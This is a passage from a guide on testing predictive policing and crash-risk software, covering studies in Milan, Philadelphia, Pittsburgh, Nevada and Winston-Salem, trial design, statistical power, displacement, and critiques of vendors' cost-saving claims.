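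Saunders and colleagues suggest that some officers used the list as a source of suspects for shootings that had already happened. A police department could present the extra arrests as a success, although the programme's purpose was to reduce gun violence. The result is also an imperfect test of the forecast, because it was unclear how officers should use the predictions, and the programme could have failed even if the list named the right people. The comparison is weaker than a randomised one, because matching can only account for differences that appear in the records.

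### Forecasting the next robbery in Milan

The most favourable evidence comes from Milan, where the police use software called KeyCrime to forecast robberies of shops, banks and other businesses. VICE News' *The Milan police have a high-tech solution to catch robbers* (2017) reports that robberies in the city had fallen by 51% since the police started using it, but this is a simple before-and-after figure. *Crime is Terribly Revealing* (Mastrobuoni, 2019) makes a much better comparison.

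KeyCrime helps police link robberies by the same offenders and predict where and when they will strike next, which is possible because robbers tend to repeat themselves. In Mastrobuoni's data, 70% of repeat robberies hit the type of business that the same offenders had targeted most often before, and 34% were in the neighbourhood they had targeted most often. If robbers had chosen evenly among the 18 types of business and 22 neighbourhoods, those shares would have been about 5%.

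Milan's two police forces, the Polizia and the Carabinieri, had similar cars and staffing, but only the Polizia used KeyCrime. At any moment the Polizia patrolled two of the city's three sectors and the Carabinieri the third, and they swapped sectors about every six hours. The rotation therefore largely determined which force dealt with a robbery, making the assignment close to random. Both forces patrolled, so the presence of patrols cannot explain a difference between them.

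The Polizia might have been better at catching robbers even without KeyCrime. Mastrobuoni checked this with the first robbery in each series, when KeyCrime had no data on earlier crimes by that group. The table uses the counts for 2008 and 2009, and treats a robbery as solved if the police made an arrest before the group committed another robbery.

| Robbery in the series | Polizia, with KeyCrime | Carabinieri, without it |
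|---|---|---|
| First | 14.8% solved (of 420) | 13.0% solved (of 161) |
| Second or later | 15.0% solved (of 513) | 5.6% solved (of 161) |

The Polizia solved a larger share of robberies than the Carabinieri, by 1.7 percentage points for first robberies and 9.4 for later ones. Subtracting the first gap from the second leaves an advantage of about 8 points, which is large given that the Carabinieri solved fewer than 6% of the later robberies. The 95% range is wide, from roughly zero to 16 points, partly because the Carabinieri figure is based on only nine solved cases.

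Another test supports the result. The Polizia team waited until the next day to interview victims, so its forecasts were out of date when the same group struck twice in one day. Mastrobuoni found that the Polizia did better than the Carabinieri only after the team had updated the forecasts. This also answers the objection that the Polizia knew the robbers better because it covered more of the city.

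This design is better than Philadelphia's for judging what a forecast adds, because both groups had patrols. But KeyCrime combined software with the work of four officers, who collected camera footage, interviewed victims, decided which robberies belonged together and gave patrols photographs of suspects and vehicles. The study compares this combination with ordinary patrolling, and a similar team without the software might have done nearly as well. The method also depends on repeat offenders whom witnesses and cameras can describe, so its success is weak evidence about software that forecasts burglaries from a map.

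The 8-point gain is in arrests. Imprisoning active robbers should also reduce robbery, but the evidence that it did is weaker. Milan's bank robberies fell from about 1.4 to 0.5 a month per 100,000 residents between 2008 and 2011, after rising for several years, while other crimes in the province showed no such reversal. Mastrobuoni compared Milan with other large Italian cities, but none had seen a similar rise beforehand. The estimated effect therefore depends partly on assuming that Milan's rise would have continued, although it might have ended anyway.

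Mastrobuoni's separate study of the same rotation shows how much ordinary patrolling matters. It found that the disruption when the two forces swapped sectors made the police 30% less likely to solve a robbery with an arrest. A city that introduced forecasts and smoother shift changes together could easily credit the forecasts with the effect of the shift changes.

### Patrol cars and warning signs on the road

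Crash-risk systems have the same problem, perhaps more severely, because drivers react to a police car within seconds. One of the six strongest studies in Lee's review, by Wyatt and Alexander (2010), concerns traffic. Police used records of crashes, crimes and drink-driving to choose where to make highly visible traffic stops. Afterwards, fatal crashes were down by 15.9% and injury crashes by 30.8%. Visible stops on any busy road might have achieved much of that, so the result does not show that using the data led to better locations than traffic officers would have chosen.

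Even if the 17% reduction in Waycare's 2018 pilot had been reliable, it would have been the combined effect of forecasts, parked patrol cars and message signs. The later Road to Zero comparison measures, at best, the effect of the troopers and signs. It could have shown the same 18% if the troopers had chosen their hours from memory.

A message sign warning of a dangerous stretch of road may slow drivers at any time of day. To separate the effect of the forecast from the effect of the warning, an agency would have to compare signs that the software switches on with signs lit for the same number of hours on a fixed rush-hour timetable.

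The Florida researchers' offline test of Waycare on Interstate 95 gives a rough idea of how much the forecast might add. The calculation assumes that a patrol car was present during every flagged afternoon period and prevented one crash in five, as in the invented county. The last column instead assumes the same number of patrols, assigned at random to afternoons in the same season.

| I-95, 3–6pm | Periods with a crash | Prevented, software's choice | Prevented, random afternoons |
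|---|---|---|---|
| January and February 2020 | 25 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| July 2020 | 22 | 2.4 | 1.4 |

The seller could compare these patrols with no patrols and claim a 13% reduction in crashes in winter and 11% in July. Random afternoon patrols would have achieved 12% and 6%. Over the two periods, about one of the 5.6 crashes prevented was due to the software, and the rest were due to the presence of patrol cars. A trooper who knew which stretches had the worst crash records might have prevented that one without the software.

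## Designing a test an agency can run

An agency that wants to know what a forecast adds on its own streets should begin with an offline test, in which nobody acts on the forecasts, like Florida's test of Waycare. The test shows whether the software picks better places than the agency already does. If it does, the agency can run a field test, acting on some forecasts and not others, to find out whether sending people to the predicted places prevents crimes or crashes.

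### The offline test

In *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime*, Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill (2020) began by testing ten methods of forecasting serious violent crime on five years of Pittsburgh police records. They tuned each method on the first two years, then made a new forecast for every week of the other three. The simplest method, which counted past crimes in each 500-foot square, did best within the top-ranked 3% of the city, about the most that police can patrol. A neural network was better only at finding temporary hot spots, where crime had recently flared up.

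An agency should include a simple method like this in its own test and have both methods flag the same number of places. Suppose a vendor's software and a map of past crashes each flag 30 road segments every weekday afternoon for six months. The lists overlap, so the comparison depends only on crashes that one list caught and the other missed. If the software alone caught 240 and the map alone caught 190, the difference is 50 crashes in the software's favor. If crashes happen independently, the standard error of that difference is √(240 + 190), or about 21, and the 95% range runs from 9 to 91. The software is probably better than the map, but perhaps only slightly.

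### Deciding in advance

Before the field test starts, the agency should write down the main outcome, the places, the start and end dates, the comparison, the method of analysis and any incidents it will leave out. Otherwise someone can search the results afterwards for a favorable number, as happened with the 35% fall in Shreveport. If a product does nothing and an analyst checks ten unrelated outcomes, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will look statistically significant at the usual 5% level (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

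The analyst can also try out the method on old records by pretending that the product started in randomly chosen places on randomly chosen dates. If much more than 5% of these trial runs show a statistically significant effect, the method is unreliable and the agency should change it before the test begins.

### Choosing a design

Every design in the table estimates what would have happened without the product. They differ in which other explanations they remove.

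| Design | What it needs | What it rules out | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random days or shifts | A response the agency can switch on and off | Differences between places, seasons and trends, apart from chance | The effect lasts into days without the response |
| Random beats or road segments | Dozens of places | The same | Too few places, or effects that spread to untreated neighbours |
| Staggered rollout | Different start dates, ideally in random order | Citywide trends and lasting differences between places | Managers start with places that have just had a bad spell |
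| Difference-in-differences | Untreated places with several years of records | Shared trends and lasting differences | The two groups were already diverging, or something else changed in one of them |
| Interrupted time series | A long run of monthly counts for one place | A steady trend and the usual seasons | Something else changed in the same month |
| Synthetic control | Long records for the treated place and many others | Trends that a mix of other places can reproduce | No mix fits, or one fits only by luck |

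Random assignment is the best choice where an agency can manage it, because it prevents anyone from picking places or days that were about to improve anyway. Most agencies have too few cars to answer every alarm, so they can draw lots to decide which alarms get one. *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (2025) describes a trial of this kind at a mental health agency with limited staff. After checking a risk model on historical data, the researchers randomly assigned people to be eligible for additional outreach or to get only the usual outreach. They offered the additional outreach to people at several levels of predicted risk, because it doesn't necessarily help those at the highest risk most. A highway agency could likewise send some patrols to medium-risk roads.

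Randomising by day suits a response whose effect fades within hours, as the effect of patrols on crime seems to. Drivers who pass the same spot every day may remember a patrol car for much longer, so a safer test design for traffic patrols is to randomise by place or keep each assignment for several weeks.

In the Pittsburgh field test, researchers split each of the city's six police zones into two halves that were similar in area and amount of violent crime. Police learned of the forecast hot spots in only one half at a time. A random draw decided which half went first, and the halves then alternated weekly for a year. Each half could therefore be compared with the other half in the same week and with itself a week later.

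If an agency can't install a product everywhere at once, it can choose the order of installation at random. Simple methods for analyzing staggered rollouts, however, compare places that get the product later with places that already have it. If the early places are still improving, the later ones look worse than they should.

If only one place uses the product, an agency can use an interrupted time series, which extends the earlier trend and compares it with the actual results. Suppose monthly crashes had been falling by one a month and stood at 40 when the product arrived. The trend alone would bring the count to 34 six months later, so a count of 33 is only one crash better than the trend, even though crashes fell by seven. Synthetic control replaces the trend line with a weighted mix of other places, such as 60% of one city's crash rate and 40% of another's, chosen because it closely matched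 the crash rate in the city being tested before the product arrived. Both methods need a long run of consistent data, which a city that has just changed its crash-reporting form may not have.

### How many crashes a test needs

Even a well-designed test can fail because crash counts vary so much by chance. Suppose that an agency counts 100 crashes in the year before a product and 83 in the year after, a fall of 17%. If crashes happen independently at a steady rate, the count in a year follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its average. The logarithm of a count then has a variance of roughly one divided by the count, and the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is:

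√(1/100 + 1/83) = 0.148

The natural logarithm of 0.83 is −0.186. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives −0.477 and 0.105, which convert back to ratios of 0.62 and 1.11. The 95% interval runs from a 38% fall to an 11% rise.

The same formula gives the number of crashes a test needs. For a result to be significant, the logarithm of the ratio has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For an 80% chance of getting such a result, the logarithm of the true ratio must be a further 0.84 standard errors away, or 2.8 in all. If the true ratio is r, the number of crashes needed in the earlier period is:

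N = 2.8² × (1 + 1/r) ÷ (ln r)²

For a true fall of 17%, r is 0.83 and N is 498, or about 500. The last column below adds a comparison area with as many crashes as the treated one, as in a difference-in-differences design. The comparison area's counts also vary by chance, which nearly doubles the N required.

| True fall | Crashes needed before, treated area only | Crashes needed before in each area, with a comparison area |
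|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6,100 | 12,100 |
| 10% | 1,500 | 2,900 |
| 17% | 500 | 950 |
| 30% | 150 | 270 |

Waycare's 2018 pilot in Las Vegas recorded 57 crashes before and 15 after, over periods of different lengths. The same method gives a 95% interval for the change in crash rate from a 53% fall to a 47% rise. At the earlier rate of 0.62 crashes a day, it would have taken more than two years to record 500 crashes, and the test would then have needed an equally long period with the system running.

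A small test can also overstate an effect. With 100 crashes beforehand, the count has to fall to 74 or lower for the drop to be statistically significant. If the true effect is a 17% reduction, the test will either miss it or show a fall of at least 26%. A vendor that runs many small pilots and publishes only the significant ones will therefore overstate its product's effect, even if every count is correct.

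Real tests usually need more data than the formula suggests, for several reasons:

- Crashes tend to vary more than a Poisson distribution allows, because ice or a holiday weekend causes many at once. If the variance is 1.5 times the average, the test needs 1.5 times as many crashes.
- Officers miss some patrols. If they make only half of them, a 17% effect shrinks to 8.5%, and the requirement rises from 500 crashes to about 2,100.
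- Without random assignment, the test needs a comparison area.

A larger comparison area reduces the number of crashes the test needs in the treated area. Wheeler (2021), in *The WDD test with different area sizes*, argues that the rest of the city can serve as the comparison if its trend runs parallel to the treated area's. If the rest of the city has ten times as many crashes, its random variation matters little, and the treated area needs about 540 crashes beforehand instead of 950.

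Even a year-long trial across a whole city can record few events. In Pittsburgh, Fitzpatrick and colleagues report 24 fewer serious violent crimes in the patrolled hot spots than in the unpatrolled ones, a fall of 25.3%. Those figures imply 71 crimes against 95, and a simple Poisson interval for the change runs from a 45% fall to a 2% rise. The researchers found a statistically significant effect with a regression that used the number of patrols each hot spot received, but officers had influenced that number. The researchers found no sign that officers had favoured hot spots with more or less crime. Still, the evidence is somewhat weaker than a significant result based on the random assignment alone would have been.

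### Why the Philadelphia trial could hardly detect an effect

The shortage of crimes was much worse in the Philadelphia trial of HunchLab's forecasts. Taylor and Ratcliffe (2020), in *Was the pope to blame?*, calculated the trial's power, which is the chance of finding a statistically significant effect if one exists. They used only the three flagged squares in each district and left out the surrounding squares that the main analysis included. At least one property crime happened in the flagged squares on 3.3% of days in the comparison districts and 1.3% in the districts with a marked car. With five districts in each group and 90 days, that is 15 district-days with a property crime against six.

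This is a 60% reduction, far more than most vendors claim. Yet even if the trial's true effect was that large, its power was only 14% by a standard formula, or 25% in simulations based on the trial's own data. A trial with 25% power misses a real effect three times out of four. The researchers then worked out how the power would have changed if they had designed the trial differently:

| Design | Power, standard formula | Power, simulation |
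|---|---|---|
| As run, comparing five districts with five | 14% | 25% |
| 180 days instead of 90 | 14% | 24% |
| Marked cars in 15 districts, five for comparison | 24% | 36% |
| 46 districts instead of ten | 32% | 63% |
| Flagged areas 5 times as large | 36% | over 99% |
| Flagged areas 10 times as large | 63% | over 99% |
| Flagged areas 15 times as large | 85% | over 99% |

The paper's title refers to Pope Francis's visit in September 2015, which drew police away and kept the property-crime phase from running longer. These estimates suggest that doubling the trial's length would have added almost nothing. The simulation makes that conclusion look more secure than it is, because the researchers created the additional 90 days by copying the original 90. Each district's good or bad luck in the first half therefore repeated exactly in the second, whereas some of it would have evened out in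 a real extension. The formula is better evidence that extra days in the same ten districts help little, because it allows for lasting differences between districts.

Larger areas make a reduction in crime easier to detect because they contain more crime. But Taylor and Ratcliffe assumed that crime would rise in proportion to the area and that one car would remain just as effective. The second assumption is doubtful when the car has to cover the equivalent of 45 squares instead of three. Taylor and Ratcliffe acknowledge that the effect would weaken, and calculate that with areas five times as large, the simulated trial could still reliably detect a 35% reduction.

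A pilot that lasts a few months and covers a handful of small squares is likely to end without a clear answer. Whether it finds "no significant effect" or an impressive percentage, the result is weak evidence about whether the product works. Ratcliffe, in *Philadelphia Predictive Policing Experiment*, estimates that a marked car in each of the city's 21 districts would prevent 256 property crimes a year. That is close to three crimes per district per quarter, multiplied up to a full year and the whole city (3 × 4 × 21 = 252), which does not make the estimate any more certain.

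An agency can estimate its own test's power from old records in much the same way. An analyst randomly picks past days or places to treat as if they had used the product, deletes a sixth of the crashes from their records to imitate a 17% effect, and runs the planned analysis. The analyst repeats this 1,000 times, and the share of runs that find a significant effect is the estimated power. If the power is well below 80%, the agency should enlarge the test before paying for it.

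### Recording whether officers followed the forecasts

If a test finds no effect, the agency needs to know whether the patrols failed or never happened. In Pittsburgh, the plan called for 45 minutes of patrol a day in each hot spot, but officers averaged 35.5. They also patrolled the comparison hot spots on their own initiative 1.9 times a week, compared with 12.9 patrols a week in the active ones. The trial therefore measured the effect of about 11 extra patrols a week.

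In Philadelphia, observers rode with officers and noted every 15 minutes whether the car was inside its assigned squares. During the property-crime phase, the share of observed cars inside their squares was at least half for fewer than four hours of the eight-hour shift. A buyer who reads that a car was "dedicated" to the forecast might assume it stayed in its squares for the whole shift.

For every forecast, an agency should log:

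- when the software issued it, for which place and hours, and with what risk score
- whether the draw assigned a patrol
- when a car or officer arrived and left, according to GPS
- what the officers did, and whether they were on foot or in a car
- why they missed a visit or left early

The log should also record visits to places that the draw did not assign a patrol. In Pittsburgh, only foot patrols were associated with lower crime, and the researchers could not have seen this if officers had logged just "patrol completed". But officers chose whether to walk or drive, so the difference may partly reflect where and when they chose to walk.

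The main analysis should compare places by the group they were randomly assigned to, even if an assigned patrol never came. Otherwise, days too busy for a patrol would be counted in the unpatrolled group, a problem that could also have distorted Nevada's Road to Zero results. The agency can then use the log to correct for missed patrols. If patrols reached 80% of the assigned places and none of the others, and crashes were 16% lower in the assigned group, then patrols reduced crashes by about 20% in the places they reached (16 ÷ 0.8).

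### Measuring displacement

A patrol may push crime or dangerous driving to the next street instead of preventing it. It may also make people nearby more careful. To find out, an analyst counts events in a ring around each treated place and compares the change with the change around similar untreated places. The counts below are invented.

| Crashes | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrolled roads | 600 | 480 | −120 |
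| Similar roads without patrols | 600 | 590 | −10 |
| Roads near the patrolled ones | 300 | 330 | +30 |
| Roads near the similar ones | 300 | 295 | −5 |

On the patrolled roads, crashes fell by 110 more than on similar roads. Nearby, they rose by 35 more than expected, so the net benefit is 75. This is the arithmetic of the weighted displacement difference, the test that Wheeler discusses. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the standard error of each result is the square root of the sum of all the counts behind it:

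| Result | Estimate | Standard error | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrolled roads | −110 | 48 | −203 to −17 |
| Nearby roads | +35 | 35 | −34 to +104 |
| Net effect | −75 | 59 | −191 to +41 |

The patrols clearly reduced crashes on the patrolled roads, but the data can't show whether they reduced crashes overall. A vendor could truthfully report "no statistically significant displacement", although the best estimate is that extra crashes on nearby roads offset almost a third of the benefit. An agency should therefore ask for the estimate and its range. The method subtracts crash counts, so it works best if the comparison roads have about as many crashes as the roads they are compared with.

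The ring should cover the places where displaced events would probably go. A small shift is hard to see among unrelated crashes if the ring is too wide, and falls outside the ring if it is too narrow. Treated and comparison places also need to be far enough apart that treating one does not affect the other. In Pittsburgh, the researchers left out squares that bordered a hot spot in the other half of the zone. They found 8.6% less serious violent crime in squares next to patrolled hot spots than in squares next to unpatrolled ones, which is weak evidence that the benefit spread and shows no sign of displacement.

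### An evaluation of AI traffic cameras

*Automated Enforcement and Traffic Safety* (Cheng, Dong and Pang, 2025, *Management Science*) applies these methods to traffic cameras in a large city in southern China. The cameras detect traffic violations and do not forecast crashes, so the results can't be used to judge crash-risk software. The study compares two types of camera. Conventional cameras take pictures when a sensor in the road detects a car running a red light or going the wrong way. Advanced cameras record video continuously and use machine learning to recognize about 30 kinds of violation.

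The city staggered the rollout, installing cameras at different junctions at different times. Cheng and colleagues followed 1,564 junctions from January 2014 to December 2016, counting police-reported crashes within 100 metres. Of these junctions, 138 got only advanced cameras and 765 only conventional ones. The comparison group was 574 junctions that got their cameras after 2016. Since the city eventually chose those junctions too, they should resemble the earlier ones more than junctions that never got a camera would.

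The cameras were not installed in random order, so the researchers checked whether junctions tended to get them after an unusually high number of crashes. Before installation, crash trends at the treated and comparison junctions did not differ significantly, and a junction's recent crashes did not predict when it would get a camera. The researchers also repeated the analysis 500 times with randomly assigned fake installations and found no consistent effect.

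| Change in log(crashes + 1) per month | Simple method | Method that allows for changing effects |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced cameras | −0.083 (−0.114 to −0.052) | −0.149 (−0.235 to −0.063) |
| Conventional cameras | +0.009 (−0.048 to +0.066) | +0.050 (−0.030 to +0.130) |

The ranges are 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors. Advanced cameras reduced crashes, while conventional ones made no detectable difference to the total. The simple method can go wrong when an effect grows over time, as the advanced cameras' effect did during the first year. The alternative method gives a larger estimate.

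Cheng and colleagues describe −0.083 as an 8.3% reduction, but the percentage was probably larger. Most junctions had no crash in a typical month, and zero has no logarithm, so the researchers added one to every count, which makes changes in such small counts look smaller than they are. According to the online appendix to *Automated Enforcement and Traffic Safety*, crashes at the junctions with advanced cameras fell from 0.560 a month before installation to 0.381 after, a drop of 32%, while the average logarithm fell by only 0.094. By that ratio, −0.083 corresponds very roughly to a fall of 28%. An agency should therefore ask for actual counts alongside any regression result.

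To test for displacement, the researchers repeated the analysis for crashes between 100 and 300 metres from each junction and found no significant change. They also found no increase in crashes involving pedestrians and cyclists, or in rear-end collisions, which might have increased if drivers braked suddenly on seeing a camera.

The journal's publisher, INFORMS, went further in its press release. *AI Traffic Enforcement Minimizes Crashes Without Shifting Risk, Study Finds* (2025) states that the cameras "reduce risks systemwide". A ring that ends at 300 metres can't support that claim, because drivers avoiding the cameras might have taken a different route and crashed several kilometres away. Comparing traffic and crashes on parallel routes would test that possibility better.

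### A protocol for a fictional city

Port Alder, an invented city, wants to know whether patrols guided by crash-risk software prevent crashes on weekdays between 3pm and 6pm. It also wants to know how much of any benefit comes from the software.

1. **Offline test.** For six months, the software and a map of the past three years' crashes each flag 30 road segments every weekday. Nobody acts on either list. The city continues only if the software catches more crashes than the map and the 95% range for its lead excludes zero.
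2. **Plan.** Before the field test, the city publishes the dates, outcome, exclusions and method of analysis.
3. **Random draw.** Analysts pair road segments with similar crash records. Every four weeks, a draw decides which segment in each pair can get patrols. Each weekday, the software flags 15 segments in each group, all at least two kilometres apart, and a marked car parks on each flagged segment in the patrol group. Officers do not see the other 15.
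4. **Main outcome.** Analysts count police-reported crashes on the flagged segments between 3pm and 6pm. They report injury crashes separately, because nearly all of those reach the records.
5. **Length.** The offline test suggests a 12% chance of a crash on each flagged segment, or 1.8 crashes an afternoon in the group without patrols. The city hopes that a patrol prevents one crash in five, and expects cars to reach 80% of their segments, so it plans for a 16% difference. The formula gives 570 crashes. Rehearsals on old records show 25% more variance than a Poisson distribution, which raises this to about 710. The test therefore needs about 400 weekdays, or a year and a half. A three-month pilot could reliably detect only a fall of about 37% or more.
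6. **Log.** GPS records show when each car arrived and left. Officers give a reason for every missed visit.
7. **Displacement.** Analysts compare crashes within one kilometre of the flagged segments in the two groups, and crashes on the segments themselves between 6pm and 9pm.
8. **Analysis.** At the end, and not before, analysts compare the two groups according to the draw and report the difference with its 95% interval. They repeat the calculation without the first week after each draw, in case drivers remember the earlier patrols.
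9. **The software's share.** Analysts multiply the additional crashes that the software's list caught offline by the share of segments patrolled and the share of crashes prevented.

Suppose 468 crashes occurred on segments the software had flagged in the six-month offline test, 50 more than on those the map had flagged, and patrols reduce crashes by the expected 16% in the field test. By patrolling half of the flagged segments, the city would prevent about 37 crashes every six months (468 × 0.5 × 0.16). Using the software instead of the map would account for only four of those (50 × 0.5 × 0.16), provided patrols work equally well on the roads either list would pick. Port Alder could compare the software with the map by sending patrols to both lists, but at 1.8 crashes an afternoon in each group, it would need about 16 years to detect a 5% difference.

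## Checking claims of cost savings

In the invented city of Port Alder, patrols guided by software would prevent about four more crashes every six months than patrols guided by a map. If an average crash costs $40,000 in repairs, medical treatment and lost work, a vendor could advertise a saving of $320,000 a year. But nearly all of that saving goes to drivers, insurers and employers. The city pays for the software, so its own spending goes up.

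### Three ledgers

Vendor figures often mix three kinds of benefit, which a buyer should enter in separate ledgers.

| Ledger | What belongs in it | Who gains | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cashable savings | Less overtime, a cancelled contract, a post left unfilled | The agency's budget | Accounts that show lower spending |
| Freed staff time | Hours that officers or analysts no longer spend on a task | Whoever benefits from their next task | Time records, and what staff did instead |
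| Benefits to society | Avoided injuries, damage and delay | Victims, drivers, insurers, employers | The number of events avoided and the value put on each |

All three can be real, but only a cashable saving lowers what the agency spends. A vendor may also count the same benefit twice. If software frees 400 hours and the department cuts 400 hours of overtime as a result, the vendor should count either the hours or the overtime pay, but not both.

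### The full cost

A return also depends on which costs the seller includes. The full list is longer than the licence fee:

- **Licence:** the annual fee, later price rises and charges for additional users
- **Integration:** links to the dispatch, records and traffic systems
- **Sensors and equipment:** purchase, installation, repair and replacement
- **Training:** the paid hours of everyone who attends, including future recruits
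- **Analysts:** time spent running the software and checking its output
- **Deployments:** officers' travel, time at the scene and paperwork, and the use of vehicles
- **Evaluation:** collecting the data and paying someone to analyse them
- **Exit:** exporting records, removing equipment and running two systems during a changeover

Integration can involve equipment that the software company doesn't sell. *Waycare Platform Deployment in Southern Nevada Traffic Management Center* describes how Nevada fitted its roadside-assistance vehicles with locators and tablets so that crews could use Waycare. The tablets also replaced paper forms, which counts as a saving in staff time.

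Deployments are the easiest cost for sellers and agencies to treat as free, because the officers are already on duty. They don't add to the budget if nobody works overtime, but they can delay responses to other callers, as the longer waits in Chicago suggest. A buyer should value an hour of officers' time the same whether the product uses it or saves it, so if a seller counts saved time at $50 an hour, time spent on deployments should be counted at that rate too.

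### Nevada's 16-fold return

Waycare claimed a 16-fold return for the Road to Zero programme, in which Nevada state troopers parked beside high-risk roads around Las Vegas. According to Carey, the programme cost $188,970, which a grant covered. AutoVision News' *Law Enforcement & Waycare Leverage Predictive AI to Reduce Crashes* gives the benefits as $3,000,993:

$3,000,993 ÷ $188,970 = 15.9

The total is stated to the dollar but rests on an estimated reduction in crashes. AutoVision News lists four benefits: less property damage, lower medical costs, less time lost to traffic delays and lower expenses for public agencies. Only the reduction in agency expenses could be cashable, and part of that saving may be the time of salaried staff who would have been paid anyway. The list omits the value of lives and of pain and suffering, so the total may be too low in that respect.

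The cost figure may also be too low. Roads & Bridges' *Leveraging technology to improve roadway and work zone safety in Nevada* reports that the grant funded five new roadside sites, each with a raised, protected platform for police. If the $188,970 covered all five, that is about $38,000 each, which leaves little to cover more than a year of troopers' pay. According to AASHTO Journal, the regional transport commission had said that Waycare's 2018 pilot needed no additional resources from state or local agencies. If the commission and its partners reasoned the same way this time, they left the troopers' pay out of the cost. A buyer should also ask whether the cost included Waycare's licence.

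If one trooper spent two hours at each of the three stretches of road on 280 weekdays, at $75 an hour for pay, benefits and the car, the 1,680 hours would cost $126,000. The table shows the return with and without this invented cost, and how the return changes if the programme prevented fewer crashes than Waycare estimated.

| True fall in crashes | Benefits | Return on the grant alone | Return with trooper time |
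|---|---|---|---|
| 18%, as estimated | $3.0 million | 15.9 | 9.5 |
| 9% | $1.5 million | 7.9 | 4.8 |
| None | $0 | 0 (a loss of $188,970) | 0 (a loss of $314,970) |

These figures assume that the benefits are proportional to the crash reduction. Carey reports that Waycare also counted a benefit from crashes being less severe, which needs its own evidence.

The programme would break even with a 1.1% fall in crashes, or 1.9% if trooper time is included. Its value to society therefore depends much less on its exact cost than on whether it prevented any crashes at all. The estimated 18% reduction is uncertain because the hours with patrols may have differed from the hours without them. The benefit-cost ratio of 16 adds little to the case for the programme, because an 18% reduction would already be a good reason to support it and the ratio is no further evidence that the reduction occurred. The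 ratio also does not separate the value of the forecasts from that of the troopers and signs.

The result is quite different for the agencies' budgets. The grant paid for the programme, but an agency that wanted to continue it would have to pay for the software, the sites and the troopers itself, while most of the benefits went to other people. Governments often spend money to benefit others, and a council may well think the programme worthwhile, but it should not expect the programme to pay for itself.

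### Gunshot detection in Winston-Salem

In 2026, SoundThinking was still advertising a return of $15–25 for every dollar that Winston-Salem, North Carolina, spent on ShotSpotter. The figure comes from *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of ShotSpotter in Winston-Salem, NC*, a March 2023 report by the Center for Crime Science and Violence Prevention at Southern Illinois University Edwardsville. *The Impact of ShotSpotter Deployment in Winston-Salem, NC* (Mares and Buettner, 2024) updated the analysis with another year of data.

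| | 2023 report | 2024 update |
|---|---|---|
| Aggravated assaults avoided per year | 51–75 | 87 |
| Value of each | $101,000–105,000 | $101,000–105,000 |
| Benefit per year | $5.1–7.9 million | $8.8–9.1 million |
| Cost per year | $230,000–350,000 | About $350,000 |
| Return per dollar | $15–25 | $26 |

SoundThinking's page combines the 87 assaults from the update with the $15–25 from the first report, which had assumed 51–75 assaults.

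Almost all of the return comes from the price put on an assault. The higher value starts from a RAND estimate of the average cost of an aggravated assault, including medical care, lost wages and the criminal justice system. The researchers raised this for inflation to $128,937, then lowered it to $104,826 because living costs in Winston-Salem are below the national average. The lower value is based on a survey that asked people how much they would pay for a given reduction in crime. The area with sensors had 30.24 aggravated assaults a month before the system arrived, and Mares and Buettner estimated that it prevented 24% of them:

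30.24 × 12 × 0.24 = 87 assaults a year

87 × $104,826 = $9.1 million

$9.1 million ÷ $350,000 = 26

#### Whose savings?

Mares and Buettner wrote that ShotSpotter may save the Winston-Salem "community" this money, and that everyone in the city shares the savings while the police bear all the costs. SoundThinking (2024) shortened this to "Saved Winston-Salem $8.4 to $8.8 million annually" in a press release and called it "annual savings for the City" in a letter to city officials. SoundThinking thus presented a benefit to society as a cashable saving, although no one had shown that the city spent less. The city was already due to switch the system off at the end of September 2024, according to SoundThinking's *Making a Big Difference in Winston-Salem, NC* (2024).

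#### What the researchers counted as costs

The $350,000 consists of $205,000 for the contract, $25,000 for vehicles and $120,000 for processing shell casings. Mares and Buettner included the casings to be cautious and assumed that each cost $100 to process. But they counted no cost for officers' time because the officers were already on duty.

According to the first report, officers spend about 55 minutes on travel and investigation per alert. Two officers responding to each of 1,500 alerts a year would spend 2,750 hours. At $50 an hour, that time is worth $137,500, which lowers the return from $26 to about $19. The return is still very high, so officers' time is not the main weakness of the calculation.

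#### The comparison area

The main weakness is the estimated 24% reduction in assaults and homicides. The first report included a simple before-and-after estimate, while the update used difference-in-differences, which is a better method. Assaults and homicides fell from 30.8 to 24.1 a month in the area with sensors and rose from 16.6 to 17.1 in a comparison area south of downtown. Comparing the sensor area with the rest of the city gave almost the same result, a 25% reduction.

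Mares and Buettner acknowledge that the two areas are not fully comparable. The city had put the sensors where gun crime was worst, and the comparison area had only about half as many gun crimes. The period before installation ran from July 2019 to August 2021, when the pandemic and the protests over the killing of George Floyd may have affected the two areas differently. If those years were unusually violent in the sensor area, some of the fall would have happened anyway. The police may also have run other programmes there. Mares and Buettner call their conclusions "highly indicative, but not definitive".

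As in Nevada, the return is high if the product has almost any effect. Preventing four assaults a year, about 1% of the total in the sensor area, would cover the $350,000. No study of three square miles could distinguish a 1% reduction from zero. The return is $13 per dollar if the true reduction was 12%, but the community lost the whole $350,000 if there was no reduction.

Results from other cities make it risky to apply the $26 figure elsewhere. Mares and Buettner themselves find it "somewhat puzzling" that theirs is one of the few studies to show a strong benefit. In Durham, Cook and Soliman declined to say whether the benefits exceeded the costs. SoundThinking, in its own summary of an August 2025 report by Pittsburgh's city controller, quotes the finding that the system "hasn't significantly reduced crime in the past few years".

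In *FY21*, a later study of a ShotSpotter expansion in St. Louis, Mares and two police analysts, Murphy and Maier, found about 40% fewer gun assaults in the new area than expected. Only 28 had occurred there since the sensors went live, and they call the result promising rather than conclusive. The police recorded far more weapons offences, but gun arrests did not rise significantly. They conclude that fully investigating every alert is an inefficient use of staff. This matters for costs because a city can pay to process thousands of casings without making more arrests.

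#### Who paid for the study

SoundThinking described the Winston-Salem research as independent. Neither report names a funder, so it is unclear from them whether SoundThinking paid for the work. The St. Louis evaluation, by contrast, names the federal grant that supported it. A buyer should ask the university and the company who paid for the Winston-Salem research, and whether the company saw or commented on a draft.

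### The cheaper districts in Shreveport

A product can also appear to save money because an agency did less with it. In its evaluation of the Shreveport forecasting trial, RAND compared the cost of special operations targeting property crime in the three districts that used forecasts with the cost in the three that used ordinary crime maps. The table gives RAND's best estimates of these costs for June to December 2012.

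| | Districts with forecasts | Districts with ordinary maps |
|---|---|---|
| Officer hours | 5,233 | 5,999 |
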